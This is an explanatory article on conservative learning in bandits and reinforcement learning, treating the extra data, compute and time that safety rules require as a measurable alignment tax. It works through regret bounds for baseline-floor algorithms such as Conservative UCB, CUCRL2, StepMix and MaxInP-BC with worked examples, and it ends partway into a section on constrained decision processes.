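# What Conservative Learning Costs: Data, Compute and Time as a Measurable Alignment Tax

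## What conservative learning is and how its cost is measured

Conservative learning is a family of methods for training a machine-learning system under a rule that limits how far it may depart from behaviour its operators already trust. Some rules keep performance from falling below a set level, some keep the system inside a safe region, and some let its behaviour change only a little at a time. Engineers want these rules because learning algorithms improve by trial and error, and the errors often affect customers or patients. But a system with less freedom to experiment usually learns less from each day of operation, so it may need more data or more time to perform as well as one without the rule.

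The extra data, compute and time that conservative learning requires are an example of an alignment tax, the AI safety term for the additional resources needed to build or run a system that reliably does what people intend, compared with an equally capable system whose developers took no such care. Most of this tax is hard to observe because developers rarely build the same system both with and without that care. With conservative learning, researchers can run the same task with and without the conservative rule and compare the resources each run used. This comparison measures only part of the tax, because staying close to a bad starting point does not make a system aligned.

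### Learning from reward

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards to make a sequence of decisions. In the standard setup, described in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), the agent observes the *state* of its environment at each step and picks an *action*. The environment then returns a *reward*, a number that scores the result, and moves to a new state. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, and learning means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible on average.

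*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that will serve for most of what follows. The manager of a fictional company, Zonlex, wants a learning algorithm to choose what appears on the landing page of the company's website. Every click earns a little money. Zonlex's engineers have spent years on the present page. Another page might earn more, but the company cannot afford to fall more than 10% behind its current revenue at any point. To add some invented numbers, suppose that the present page wins a click from 10% of visitors, page A would win 12% and page B only 4%, and the manager knows only the first figure.

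The action is the choice of page, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. If all visitors are alike, there is only one state and the problem is a *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machines a gambler must try to learn which pays best. If the choice may depend on who is visiting, the problem is a *contextual bandit*. The state then differs from visitor to visitor, but the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next. In full reinforcement learning, actions also affect later states. For example, a page crammed with special offers might win a click today but put the visitor off coming back.

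An agent in that position has to weigh later rewards against present ones. The usual device is a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks each reward according to how far off it is:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

In Murphy's illustration with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so $\gamma = 0.99$ corresponds to an expected future of about 100 steps. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which reward counts. It may be fixed in advance, as when Zonlex plans for the next five years, or infinite.

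Theorists judge learning by two quantities. The first, *regret*, is the total reward lost during learning compared with always acting optimally. Over 1,000 visitors, page A would collect 120 clicks on average. Showing everybody the present page collects 100, a regret of 20, and adds another 20 for each further thousand visitors. Splitting the visitors evenly among the three pages collects about 87, a regret of 33, but gives Zonlex some evidence about pages A and B that it can use. Because an agent that never learns keeps adding regret at the same rate, Wu and colleagues count an agent as learning only if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $n$. Good algorithms limit regret to roughly $\sqrt{n}$, or even $\log n$.

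*Sample complexity* is the number of interactions or data points that a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. For a click rate, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number. To estimate the rate to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of error of at most $\delta$, it is enough to observe

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

visitors. For one percentage point either way and 95% confidence, that comes to about 18,400 visitors per page, which is just about what it takes to separate a 12% page from a 10% one. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number. Small improvements are expensive to detect even for a learner with no safety rule at all, and a conservative method starts from that bill.

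### Three kinds of rule

The manager's demand belongs to the kind of rule that protects the performance of a *baseline policy*, an existing policy that works acceptably and serves both as a fallback and as the standard of comparison. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, wrote the demand as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_{a_i} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_{b_i} \qquad \text{for every } t,$$

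where $r_{a_i}$ is the expected reward of the action the agent took in round $i$, $r_{b_i}$ is the expected reward of the action the baseline would have taken, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the baseline's earnings that the operator will risk. Zonlex has $\alpha = 0.1$. The words "for every $t$" matter a good deal, because they stop the learner from running up early losses against profits it expects to make later. And since the agent learns from random data, nobody can promise that the inequality holds for certain. The promise is that it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, for some small $\delta$ that the operator picks.

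In the Zonlex example, the floor delays exploration. It is set at 90% of the present page's rate, or 0.09 clicks per visitor. Each visitor who sees the present page yields 0.10 clicks on average, which adds 0.01 to a reserve. With no data on an untried page, the agent has to allow for the possibility that it yields nothing, which would reduce the reserve by 0.09. Nine visitors therefore have to see the present page before a tenth can see a new one. The rule restricts the agent most at the start, when it has the least evidence. Once its cautious estimate for page A passes 9%, it can show that page without threatening the floor.

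The demand is harder to state once actions affect later states, and *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers several versions. Comparing the long-run average rewards of the agent's policies and the baseline can mislead, because a policy's long-run average may be far from what it earns in the few steps for which the agent runs it. An operator would really like the agent's realised reward never to fall below the baseline's, but no algorithm can achieve this. A more workable standard is the reward the baseline would collect on average over the same number of steps.

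Safety limits are a different kind of rule because they concern something other than the reward, and high reward cannot make up for breaking them. Zonlex might allow at most one complaint per thousand visitors, however many clicks a page gets, and a factory might require a robot arm to stay out of the space where people walk. A limit on the finished policy can lower its performance, and enforcing the limit throughout learning can also increase the data needed, because it rules out some experiments. Wu and colleagues remarked that, as far as they knew, earlier work on safe reinforcement learning had used constraints on return to narrow the set of eligible policies and had not tried to maintain them while the agent was still learning.

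The remaining kind of rule restricts how the policy changes. Trust-region methods, a common choice for training neural networks, keep each new policy close to the one before it. In language-model training, a KL penalty similarly penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model. Even a small change can make a policy worse, so *guaranteed-improvement methods* adopt a new policy only after showing, with high probability, that it is no worse than the old one beyond a stated tolerance. In the usual setting, as Kazerouni and colleagues describe it, a company has a batch of data from its current strategy, an algorithm derives a new policy from that data, and the company wants to know before deployment whether the new policy will do at least as well. At Zonlex this would mean leaving the present page alone until the evidence for page A had passed a statistical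 test.

### The alignment tax

The word "tax" has a separate origin. Wiktionary traces *alignment tax* to a talk that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave at the EA Global conference in San Francisco in August 2019. It notes that Christiano attributed the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI. Christiano described a tension between making an AI robustly try to do what its user wants and making it competent, and defined the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". One can then either persuade the people in charge to accept the tax or do technical research to reduce it. In a comment on the online version of the talk, *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the researcher Rohin Shah described the tax as "extra technical cost for safety".

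Yudkowsky's own version, in *Aligning adds time*, counts only time. It compares a responsible project that hurries where it can, while keeping at least a 25% chance of success, with a project that cuts every corner. Both have the same ideas and similar computing resources. Yudkowsky proposes that the responsible project will normally take at least 50% longer, or two years longer, whichever is less. He supports this with analogies, including NASA software that cost 100 times as much per line as ordinary code and the extra care that surgeons take with people compared with plants. These analogies make it plausible that strong safety demands slow a project down, but they vary too much to show how long a delay any particular method would cause. A learning rule such as Zonlex's is also much narrower than a project's whole safety effort.

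AI laboratories soon gave the term a narrower meaning, the performance a model loses when its developer aligns it. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) tested language models with and without a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. They found a small drop in scores, which they called a tax. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the formatting of the questions changed the scores much more than the prompt did, so such benchmarks may not measure small differences reliably. More recently, *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) used a similar term for the extent to which training a model on one value shifts its other values, which is unrelated to data, compute or time.

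Jan Leike, then the head of alignment research at OpenAI, separated three meanings of the term in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the model. A *development tax* is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computation and payments to the people who rate the model's answers. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned well enough to release. Leike guessed that aligning InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model underneath it. The alignment pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3, and later about three, because the team could reuse data and code. Leike warned against extrapolating from the shorter time, since more capable models would eventually need alignment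 methods that did not yet exist.

Test scores are hard to compare with money, so Leike proposed converting lost performance into extra computation. Suppose the original model reaches performance $Z$ on some task and the aligned model reaches only $Z'$. If the aligned model needs $T\%$ more computation at the time of use (*inference*) to reach $Z$, the tax is $T\%$. One simple way to spend the extra computation is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model produces $n$ answers and a scoring procedure keeps the best. A model that needs best-of-2 on every task uses twice the original computation, so the tax is 100%.

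Leike's other example contains a slip. If the model needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, the essay multiplies 4 by 10% and arrives at a tax of 40%. But those tasks would have cost one run each anyway. The correct sum, as a commenter pointed out under the LessWrong linkpost on Leike's three kinds of alignment taxes, is

$$0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.3,$$

or 30% more than before. In general, best-of-$n$ on a fraction $f$ of tasks costs an extra $f(n-1)$, leaving aside whatever it costs to score the candidates. Whether 30% is a lot depends on the buyer. Leike thought that in a competitive market even 10% might be too much.

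### The cost ratio and what it counts

The useful idea in Leike's conversion is to hold performance fixed and let resources vary. The same idea works for learning. Let $N_{\text{cons}}(p)$ be the amount of some resource that a conservative method needs to reach performance $p$, and $N_{\text{free}}(p)$ the amount that unconstrained learning needs on the same task. The *cost ratio* is

$$\rho(p) = \frac{N_{\text{cons}}(p)}{N_{\text{free}}(p)}.$$

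A ratio of 1 means that safety requires nothing extra, and 1.3 means a tax of 30%. The ratio depends on $p$, because a method may reach a mediocre level as fast as its rival but take far longer over the last few percent. It also matters whether the tax is incurred once or repeatedly. Zonlex needs extra resources for cautious learning while it learns, whereas a developer whose model needs best-of-2 uses extra compute for every answer.

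Conservative learning may require more samples, computation or wall-clock time, and an increase in one does not imply an increase in the others. In the algorithm of Kazerouni and colleagues, the agent does not update its estimates on rounds when it falls back on the baseline, because it already knows what the baseline earns. Those rounds use up samples without improving the estimates. In every round, the algorithm also works out the worst outcome consistent with the data so far, which takes computation but no extra samples. Wall-clock time includes resets, repairs and waiting, so a cautious robot might need more trials than a reckless one and still finish earlier because it spends less time being reset and repaired. Final performance is a fourth measure, and the natural one when the budget is fixed, for example at a million samples for each method. There is no general way to convert between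 the four measures. Needing twice as many samples is trivial if they come from a fast simulator, but may be ruinous if each one is a patient.

The size of a percentage tax also depends on what it is a percentage of. Leike gives the example of AI systems doing alignment research that would cost 1% of the next model's development budget before any tax. A tax of 1,000% raises that to 11%, which a developer might well accept. The same tax on the whole budget would multiply it by eleven.

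How the cost changes as learning goes on matters as much as its size at any one moment. An *additive* cost is a bounded extra amount. If caution requires 5,000 extra Zonlex visitors whatever the scale of the problem, the ratio of cautious to unconstrained learning is 1.25 when unconstrained learning needs 20,000 visitors and 1.01 when it needs 500,000. A *multiplicative* cost grows in proportion to the problem, so a factor of 1.25 on the larger problem means 125,000 extra visitors. Both patterns occur in theory, even for the same safety rule. Wu and colleagues showed that an agent incurs a multiplicative penalty in regret if it builds up a large reserve on the old page before experimenting, but an additive one if it alternates between saving and experimenting. A large cost may therefore come from an inefficient algorithm rather than from the rule itself. However, these results bound regret,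 meaning lost reward, and such a bound does not translate directly into a ratio of visitors or computing hours.

A weakness of measured ratios is that they depend on which unconstrained method is chosen for comparison. Suppose a conservative algorithm needs 30,000 visitors to find page A. Its cost ratio is 1.25 against a well-tuned unconstrained algorithm that needs 24,000, but 0.5 against a crude test that divides visitors evenly among the pages and needs 60,000. The second comparison makes caution appear to save data. Both ratios are correct, but only the comparison with the best available unconstrained method measures what a competitor would gain by dropping the rule. The choice of performance measure can even make a loss appear as a gain. InstructGPT scored lower than its unaligned predecessor on some standard benchmarks, but Leike reports that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter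 version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The cost ratio is undefined at any level of performance the conservative agent can never reach. The baseline rule at Zonlex only delays the discovery of page A, so an agent with enough visitors still gets to 12%. But if a safety limit forbids page A because it draws too many complaints, the best permitted page may stop at 11%, and no number of visitors will bring the conservative agent to 12%. At that level $N_{\text{cons}}$ is infinite. The ratio remains meaningful at every level the agent can reach, but beyond that the cost has to be measured as lost performance, which in this example is one click per hundred visitors for as long as the limit stands. Vivek Hebbar draws a similar line for advanced AI in a note on the Alignment Forum, keeping the phrase "alignment tax" for situations where an aligned system needs between 1% and 100 times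 more computation. Where the overhead is many orders of magnitude larger, or where nobody knows how to build the safe system with any realistic amount of computation, Hebbar says that alignment is simply unsolved.

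## Theory: the cost of never falling far below a baseline

Theorists understand the losses from Zonlex's revenue floor better than those from any other conservative rule. For the simplest case, with one kind of visitor and a fixed set of pages, Wu and colleagues proved an upper limit on what a good algorithm loses by obeying the floor and a nearly matching lower limit on what every algorithm must lose in the worst case. Later papers extended the analysis to visitors who differ, to actions with lasting effects, and to agents that see only which of two options a person prefers. In most of these settings, caution adds a bounded amount to what the algorithm loses while learning.

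### Saving first, or testing each round

Suppose there are $K$ untried options, numbered 1 to $K$, and a default numbered 0. Option $i$ earns $\mu_i$ per round on average, a number between 0 and 1, and its *gap* $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the best option's average and its own. Let $I_s$ be the option the agent plays in round $s$, and $n$ the total number of rounds. The reserve in the Zonlex example, which Wu and colleagues call the *budget*, is after $t$ rounds

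$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{I_s} - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t .$$

The agent has to keep $Z_t$ at or above zero with probability at least $1-\delta$, and each play of the default adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to $Z_t$.

Both methods that Wu and colleagues compared start from UCB ("upper confidence bound"), a standard unconstrained algorithm. In each round, UCB computes the highest average that each option could plausibly have, given the data so far, and plays the option with the highest one. Its total regret over $n$ rounds is at most $R_{\text{worst}}$, which is roughly $\sqrt{Kn}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best option earns at least as much as the default, so UCB also never falls more than $R_{\text{worst}}$ behind the default.

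That suggests a simple plan, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst. The agent plays the default until it has saved $R_{\text{worst}}$, and then runs UCB without further checks. Since each default round saves $\alpha\mu_0$, the saving takes

$$t_0 = \frac{R_{\text{worst}}}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

rounds. During that time the agent loses $\Delta_0$ per round and learns nothing about the alternatives. Its regret from saving is therefore $\Delta_0/(\alpha\mu_0)$ times $R_{\text{worst}}$. This is a multiplicative cost of order $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$: if UCB's possible losses grow tenfold, so does the saving period.

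BudgetFirst is wasteful because it guards in advance against everything UCB might lose over the whole horizon. Conservative UCB, the second method, guards only against a loss on the next step. In each round $t$, it does the following.

1. For every option, it computes a range that contains the true average with high probability. The range narrows as the agent plays the option more often.
2. It picks the option with the highest upper end, exactly as UCB would.
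3. It computes a pessimistic budget, in which every past play and the proposed play count only at the lower end of their ranges.
4. If the pessimistic budget is at least zero, it plays the proposed option. Otherwise it plays the default.

To see why this costs so much less, consider the last round in which the agent plays the default. The test failed in that round, so the savings from earlier default plays, at $\alpha\mu_0$ each, must have been smaller than the amount that the other options had put at risk. But that amount is limited. UCB gives up on an option with gap $\Delta_i$ after about $4L/\Delta_i^2$ plays, where $L$ is a confidence term that grows only with the logarithm of $n$, and options that earn more than the floor put money back. Writing $T_0(n)$ for the number of default plays in $n$ rounds, Wu and colleagues obtain

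$$T_0(n) \le \frac{2}{\alpha\mu_0}\left(K+1+3L\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{w_i}\right),$$

where $w_i$ is the larger of $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_0-\Delta_i$. Each default play loses $\Delta_0$. Adding these losses to UCB's own gives a total regret of order

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}.$$

The first term comes from learning, and an unconstrained agent incurs it too. The second comes from the floor and depends on $n$ only through the logarithm in $L$. The count $T_0(n)$ is also the closest measure here of how many extra samples the floor requires. An agent that already knows $\mu_0$ learns nothing from a default round, so it needs $T_0(n)$ extra rounds to explore as much as UCB.

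### The bounds in numbers

With four alternatives, a default that earns 0.5, and constants and logarithms left out, the learning term is $\sqrt{4n}$ and the safety term is $4/(0.5\alpha)$. BudgetFirst has to play the default for $\sqrt{4n}/(0.5\alpha)$ rounds before it starts exploring.

| $\alpha$ | Rounds | Learning term | Safety term, Conservative UCB | Saving period, BudgetFirst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
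| 0.1 | 10,000 | 200 | 80 | 4,000 rounds |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 80 | 40,000 rounds |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 200 | 800 | 40,000 rounds |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 400,000 rounds |

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the floor adds 40% to the regret bound at 10,000 rounds and 4% at a million. If a manager will risk only 1%, the safety term is 800, four times the learning term at 10,000 rounds. BudgetFirst would need more than 10,000 rounds to build up its budget at that setting.

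The result is less favorable once the logarithms are included. Wu and colleagues give a simple formula for $L$, and with $\delta = 1/n$ it comes to about 76 at 10,000 rounds. The safety term contains $L$ and the learning term only $\sqrt{L}$, so in the first row of the table they become roughly 6,100 and 1,750 respectively. Both exceed the 1,000 that an agent would lose by playing the default in every round if the best option earned 0.6. At a million rounds the safety term is still about 43% of the learning term. The theorem is therefore good evidence about how the loss from the safety constraint grows, but not about how large it is over a few thousand rounds.

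The cost also depends on how good the default is, because the agent loses only $\Delta_0$ each time it falls back on it. If the default is close to the best option and most alternatives are clearly worse, UCB discards them quickly and the safety term stays small even for a tiny $\alpha$.

Wu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid the safety term in the worst case. They consider a world in which all $K$ alternatives are worse than the default by some small $\Delta$, and variants of it in which one of them is better by $\Delta$. To tell these worlds apart, the agent must try each alternative about $1/(4\Delta^2)$ times, which in the first world loses a total of about $K/(4\Delta)$. The floor allows a total loss of $\alpha\mu_0 n$, and the trials would use all of it if $\Delta = K/(4\alpha\mu_0 n)$. An agent that respects the floor must then sometimes miss the better option, and over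 $n$ rounds that mistake adds $n\Delta$, or $K/(4\alpha\mu_0)$, to its regret. With exact constants, every algorithm has, in some world, a regret of at least about $K/(51.5\,\alpha\mu_0)$ or $\sqrt{Kn}/7.2$, whichever is larger. Apart from logarithms and constants, this matches what Conservative UCB achieves. Because the bound is the larger of the two expressions rather than their sum, it establishes extra regret from the floor only when the first is larger. In the example with 10,000 rounds, that happens when $\alpha$ is below about 0.6%. At the 10% that Zonlex can risk, the theorem does not rule out that the floor adds almost no regret.

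This extra regret arises only because the agent has to try an option to learn about it. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when the agent sees, after every round, what each option would have earned, it can stay within a constant amount of the default with essentially no increase in its regret against the best option.

### How much of the cost is necessary

Wu and colleagues also simulated the problem with a default that earned 0.5 on average, one better option at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. Each data point averaged about 4,000 runs. They first fixed the horizon at 10,000 rounds and varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and Conservative UCB's regret rose above UCB's as the floor became stricter. They then fixed $\alpha$ at 0.1 and lengthened the horizon, and Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as UCB. The results changed little when the algorithm also had to learn the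 default's average reward.

The simulations included a rival algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, that has to meet the floor only in the final round. It had much less regret than Conservative UCB because it could explore early, but it fell below the floor in the early rounds. Worst-case theorems can miss such differences, since the lower bound is the same whether the floor applies in every round or only in the last one.

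In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) gave Conservative UCB an oracle that evaluated the safety condition exactly, in place of the usual pessimistic estimate. Its regret fell almost to that of plain UCB, while the ordinary version's was much higher. This indicates that most of the extra regret in practice comes from the agent not knowing how much budget it has, since the floor itself added little regret in that simulation.

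Garcelon and colleagues used this finding to design a less conservative algorithm for the contextual problem, in which each option has a list of $d$ features and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The older test, from Kazerouni and colleagues, estimates past earnings through the uncertain weights. The new one adds up the rewards the agent has received, which shrinks the error margin on past earnings by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. The new algorithm also considers every option that passes the test before falling back on the default. These changes reduced regret on synthetic and real-world problems, although the theoretical bound stayed the same order. Regret fell further when Garcelon and colleagues checked the floor only at set dates, as a manager might review the figures every few days.

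In Wu and colleagues' bound, the safety term still grows with the logarithm of the horizon. Kazerouni and colleagues removed this growth for the contextual problem by proving that their agent falls back on the baseline only a fixed number of times, however long it runs. That number can be large, since their bound on it has a leading factor of $114d^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features, a budget that grows by 0.05 per default round and the noise terms set to 1, the bound can reach 228,000 rounds before multiplying by a squared logarithm.

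*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) gives a stronger guarantee with an additive cost that does not depend on the horizon. The floor applies to the money actually received and holds with certainty. Before each exploratory play, the agent checks that it would stay above the floor even if the play earned nothing. It can do this because the default pays a known, fixed amount, like interest on a bank deposit. The method also works if the default's reward varies within a known range, provided the bottom of the range is above zero. Zonlex's page would not qualify, since any visitor may fail to click.

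### When a bad move has lasting effects

In a bandit problem, playing the default always rebuilds the budget at the same rate, but in full reinforcement learning it may not. If Zonlex's experiments with special offers drive regular visitors away, the old page will earn less when the company goes back to it than if the company had never left it. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* analyses this problem. An action can look safe for one step and still lead to states from which even the baseline policy recovers slowly, so the agent has to evaluate whole policies, not just single actions.

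The paper's algorithm, CUCRL2, builds a set of models of the environment that fit the data and finds the policy that would do best under the most favourable one. It then evaluates that policy under the least favourable model, adds similarly pessimistic estimates for the policies it has already run, and compares the total with what the baseline would have earned. If the total falls short, it runs the baseline instead. The comparison must also account for how long the new policy will run, because the algorithm cannot change policy at every step.

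The agent may then need the baseline far more often than in a bandit problem. Over $T$ steps, the main term in the bound on the number of baseline steps is of order

$$\frac{(D+\Upsilon)\sqrt{SAT}}{\alpha g_b},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $g_b$ is the baseline's long-run average reward per step, and $D$ and $\Upsilon$ are travel times between states. For $D$, one takes the two states that are hardest to connect and asks how long the quickest policy needs on average. For $\Upsilon$, one asks the same about the slowest policy, and the answer may be enormous. The analysis needs $\Upsilon$ to be finite, which means that no policy can get stuck for good.

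Total regret still grows as $\sqrt{T}$, as it does for the unconstrained algorithm, and the paper concludes that CUCRL2 satisfies the floor "without compromising the learning performance". This conclusion holds for the growth rate, but the safety term now grows as fast as the learning term and has $\alpha$ in its denominator. The bound therefore allows regret to remain a constant factor higher than the unconstrained algorithm's, however large $T$ becomes. It is unknown whether regret is actually that much higher, because the paper proves no matching lower bound and leaves open whether the dependence on $\Upsilon$ is necessary.

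In a small stock-control test, the agent managed a warehouse with room for six items. It started from a baseline that earned 0.565 per step, compared with 0.603 for the best possible policy. Over 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 first followed the baseline, then alternated between the baseline and exploration, and finally behaved like the unconstrained algorithm. The first phase lasted longer when $\alpha$ was smaller. CUCRL2 stayed at or above the floor throughout, while the unconstrained algorithm fell below it in a significant share of the first 15,000 steps.

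Regular resets remove most of the difficulty. If episodes have a fixed length and all begin in the same state, a bad episode does not affect the next. The number of baseline episodes then grows only logarithmically with the total number of steps, and the problem again resembles a bandit.

Episodes also allow a stricter rule than the floors so far, which apply to accumulated reward and so let good rounds offset bad ones. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, required the expected reward of every episode to stay above a threshold, so the agent cannot use surplus reward from earlier episodes to offset a bad one. This matters for a robot learning to walk, because a hundred good walks don't make up for a fall that breaks it.

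Their algorithm, StepMix, explores within each episode instead. It constructs a series of policies that follow the baseline for the first few steps and then switch to the most promising policy found so far. Switching earlier provides more information but carries more risk. StepMix finds the earliest switch that passes a pessimistic test, then mixes in just enough of the next, riskier policy to use up the remaining slack. If no policy passes, it runs the baseline for the whole episode.

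Surprisingly, the cost is still additive. Let $H$ be the number of steps in an episode, $\kappa$ the amount by which an episode's expected reward may fall below the baseline's, and $\Delta_0$ now the baseline's shortfall against the best policy over an episode. The floor then adds regret of order

$$H^3SA\,\Delta_0\left(\frac{1}{\kappa^2}+\frac{S}{\kappa}\right),$$

which does not depend on the number of episodes, except through logarithms. Earlier algorithms for general limits in each episode had bounds in which $1/\kappa$ multiplied the entire learning cost. Li and colleagues describe their safety term as matching, up to a constant, a lower bound that other researchers proved in 2022 for the weaker, cumulative rule. That lower bound contains $1/(\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0))$ where StepMix has $1/\kappa^2$. The two are close when the permitted loss is comparable to the baseline's shortfall,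 but if $\kappa$ is a tenth of $\Delta_0$ they differ by a factor of eleven. Very strict floors may thus be cheaper than StepMix makes them, or the episode rule may really cost more than the cumulative one.

In simulations with five states, five actions and three steps per episode, StepMix never fell below the threshold and still found the best policy. It took longer to find that policy when the threshold was higher, and a better baseline helped.

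### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to choose between two options than to score one, and developers commonly use such choices to fine-tune language models. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (October 2026) studied the baseline floor under this kind of feedback in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*. In each round, the agent shows a user two items and learns only which one the user prefers. Each item has a hidden utility, and the chance that the user prefers one to the other depends on the difference between their utilities.

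Deb and colleagues proved that reusing the safety test of Kazerouni and colleagues with comparison feedback can fail completely. The test requires a pessimistic estimate of total earnings, but comparisons reveal only the differences between utilities, not their common level. If every item were worth 0.3 less, users would make exactly the same choices.

Their counterexample has two items per round, each with a utility of 0.5 plus a small amount that varies from item to item. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the variable part is at most 0.225. The baseline always picks the worse item, so no pair the agent could show would break the floor. But the agent cannot rule out that the common 0.5 is zero, so its pessimistic estimate for an exploratory pair is at most 0.225, while the floor is at least 0.45. To pass the test, it must play the baseline in at least 45% of rounds for as long as it runs. Its regret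 then grows in proportion to time, which by the usual standard means it is not learning. This happens even if the agent is given the baseline's exact utility, because the old test applies that value only to baseline rounds and never uses it to work out the level of the other items.

The result applies only to the unchanged test. Deb and colleagues point out that subtracting the baseline's utility from each item's would cancel the common level and fix the test. Their algorithm for linear utilities, MaxInP-BC, avoids absolute levels. It scores an item by its chance of beating the best one available, so the best item scores ½, and it gives each pair the score of its better item. The agent uses past comparisons to compute $c_t$, a bound on how far any item still in contention can fall short of the best. The pair it wants to show therefore scores at least $\tfrac12 - c_t/4$, and the agent shows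 that pair if the budget can cover this worst case.

Comparing the baseline with itself is a coin toss, so an agent that fell back to that comparison would learn nothing just when it most needed information. Since the floor counts only the better item of a pair, any pair that includes the baseline is safe. MaxInP-BC therefore pairs the baseline with the item it would learn most about. Deb and colleagues proved that this comparison carries at least half the uncertainty of the one the agent had to reject, so fallbacks also help bring $c_t$ under control.

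From this it follows that the cost does not depend on the horizon. The sum of all the $c_t$ up to round $t$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{t}$, while the safety credits grow at least in proportion to $t$. After some round the credits always cover the uncertainty, and the agent never falls back again. The total regret over $T$ rounds is of order

$$\frac{d\sqrt{T}}{m} + \frac{\Delta_{\max}\, d^2}{m^2\,\alpha^2\, s_{\min}^2},$$

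where $d$ is the number of features, $\Delta_{\max}$ is the baseline's largest shortfall in utility, $s_{\min}$ is its lowest possible score, and $m$ measures how sensitive users' choices are to differences in utility, at the point where they are least sensitive. The square on $\alpha$ makes strictness expensive: halving the permitted loss quadruples the safety term, where in Wu and colleagues' bound it only doubles. No one has yet proved a lower bound for this setting, so a better algorithm might do away with the square.

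Deb and colleagues ran 50 simulated problems of 10,000 rounds each for two versions of the method. With linear utilities and $\alpha = 0.05$, the unconstrained algorithm's average score fell to 84% of the baseline's and stayed below the permitted 95% for about the first 100 rounds. The conservative algorithm, MaxInP-BC, never fell below 99%, but its regret was 1.39 times that of the unconstrained algorithm. With more general utilities and $\alpha = 0.02$, the conservative version had 2.69 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart. At $\alpha = 0.05$ or above the difference disappeared, and the conservative version sometimes did better. Deb and colleagues tuned the confidence margins to values that the theory does not cover (for MaxInP-BC, a twentieth of the theoretical margin), so the theorem does not guarantee the absence of violations they observed.

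### What the results assume

Nearly all of these theorems assume that the agent knows the baseline's performance. Kazerouni and colleagues defend this by arguing that the baseline is usually the company's current strategy, for which it has plenty of data. The assumption is not critical in bandit problems. When the agent has to learn $\mu_0$ as it goes, a constant in Wu and colleagues' bound rises from 6 to 7, and MaxInP-BC can work with upper and lower limits on the baseline's score.

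Not knowing the baseline's performance is a bigger disadvantage when actions have lasting effects. CUCRL2 relies on knowing both the baseline's long-run average reward and how much that reward depends on the starting state, and the paper calls the version without this knowledge "very pessimistic". Li and colleagues instead extract a baseline from records of an unknown policy that is known to be safe. Their guarantee requires a number of recorded episodes of order $H^5SA/\kappa^2$, so doubling the length of an episode multiplies the requirement by 32. A developer without such records would have to collect them first, and the regret does not include that data collection.

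The baseline also has to be good enough to be worth protecting. In the bounds for Conservative UCB and CUCRL2, the baseline's reward is in the denominator of the safety term, because an agent playing a low-reward baseline builds up little reward that it can risk on exploration. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and four alternatives, the term is 80 for a baseline that earns 0.5 and 800 for one that earns 0.05, even though the floor in the second case guarantees almost no reward.

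Most of the theorems also assume that the environment does not change while the agent learns. Wu and colleagues also studied a setting in which the default's reward stays fixed but the alternatives' rewards can change in any way, even as if an opponent had chosen them. The safety term in their bound then has $(\alpha\mu_0)^2$ in the denominator, which raises the 80 to 1,600, ignoring logarithmic factors. They could not say whether the problem is that much harder or whether the increase comes from a weakness in their algorithm or analysis.

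Finally, the bandit results assume that average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so one bad choice can use up at most one unit of the budget in expectation. This assumption suits clicks but not a robot arm that might injure someone, because no amount of earlier good work can offset an injury. Engineers use strict safety limits for such cases instead.

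## Theory: the cost of obeying safety limits

A factory might want a robot arm to move as many parts as possible while keeping the damage it does under a fixed limit. Theorists model tasks with a safety limit of this kind as *constrained Markov decision processes*. Each action earns a reward between 0 and 1 and does damage between 0 and 1, and the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi} V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le b,$$

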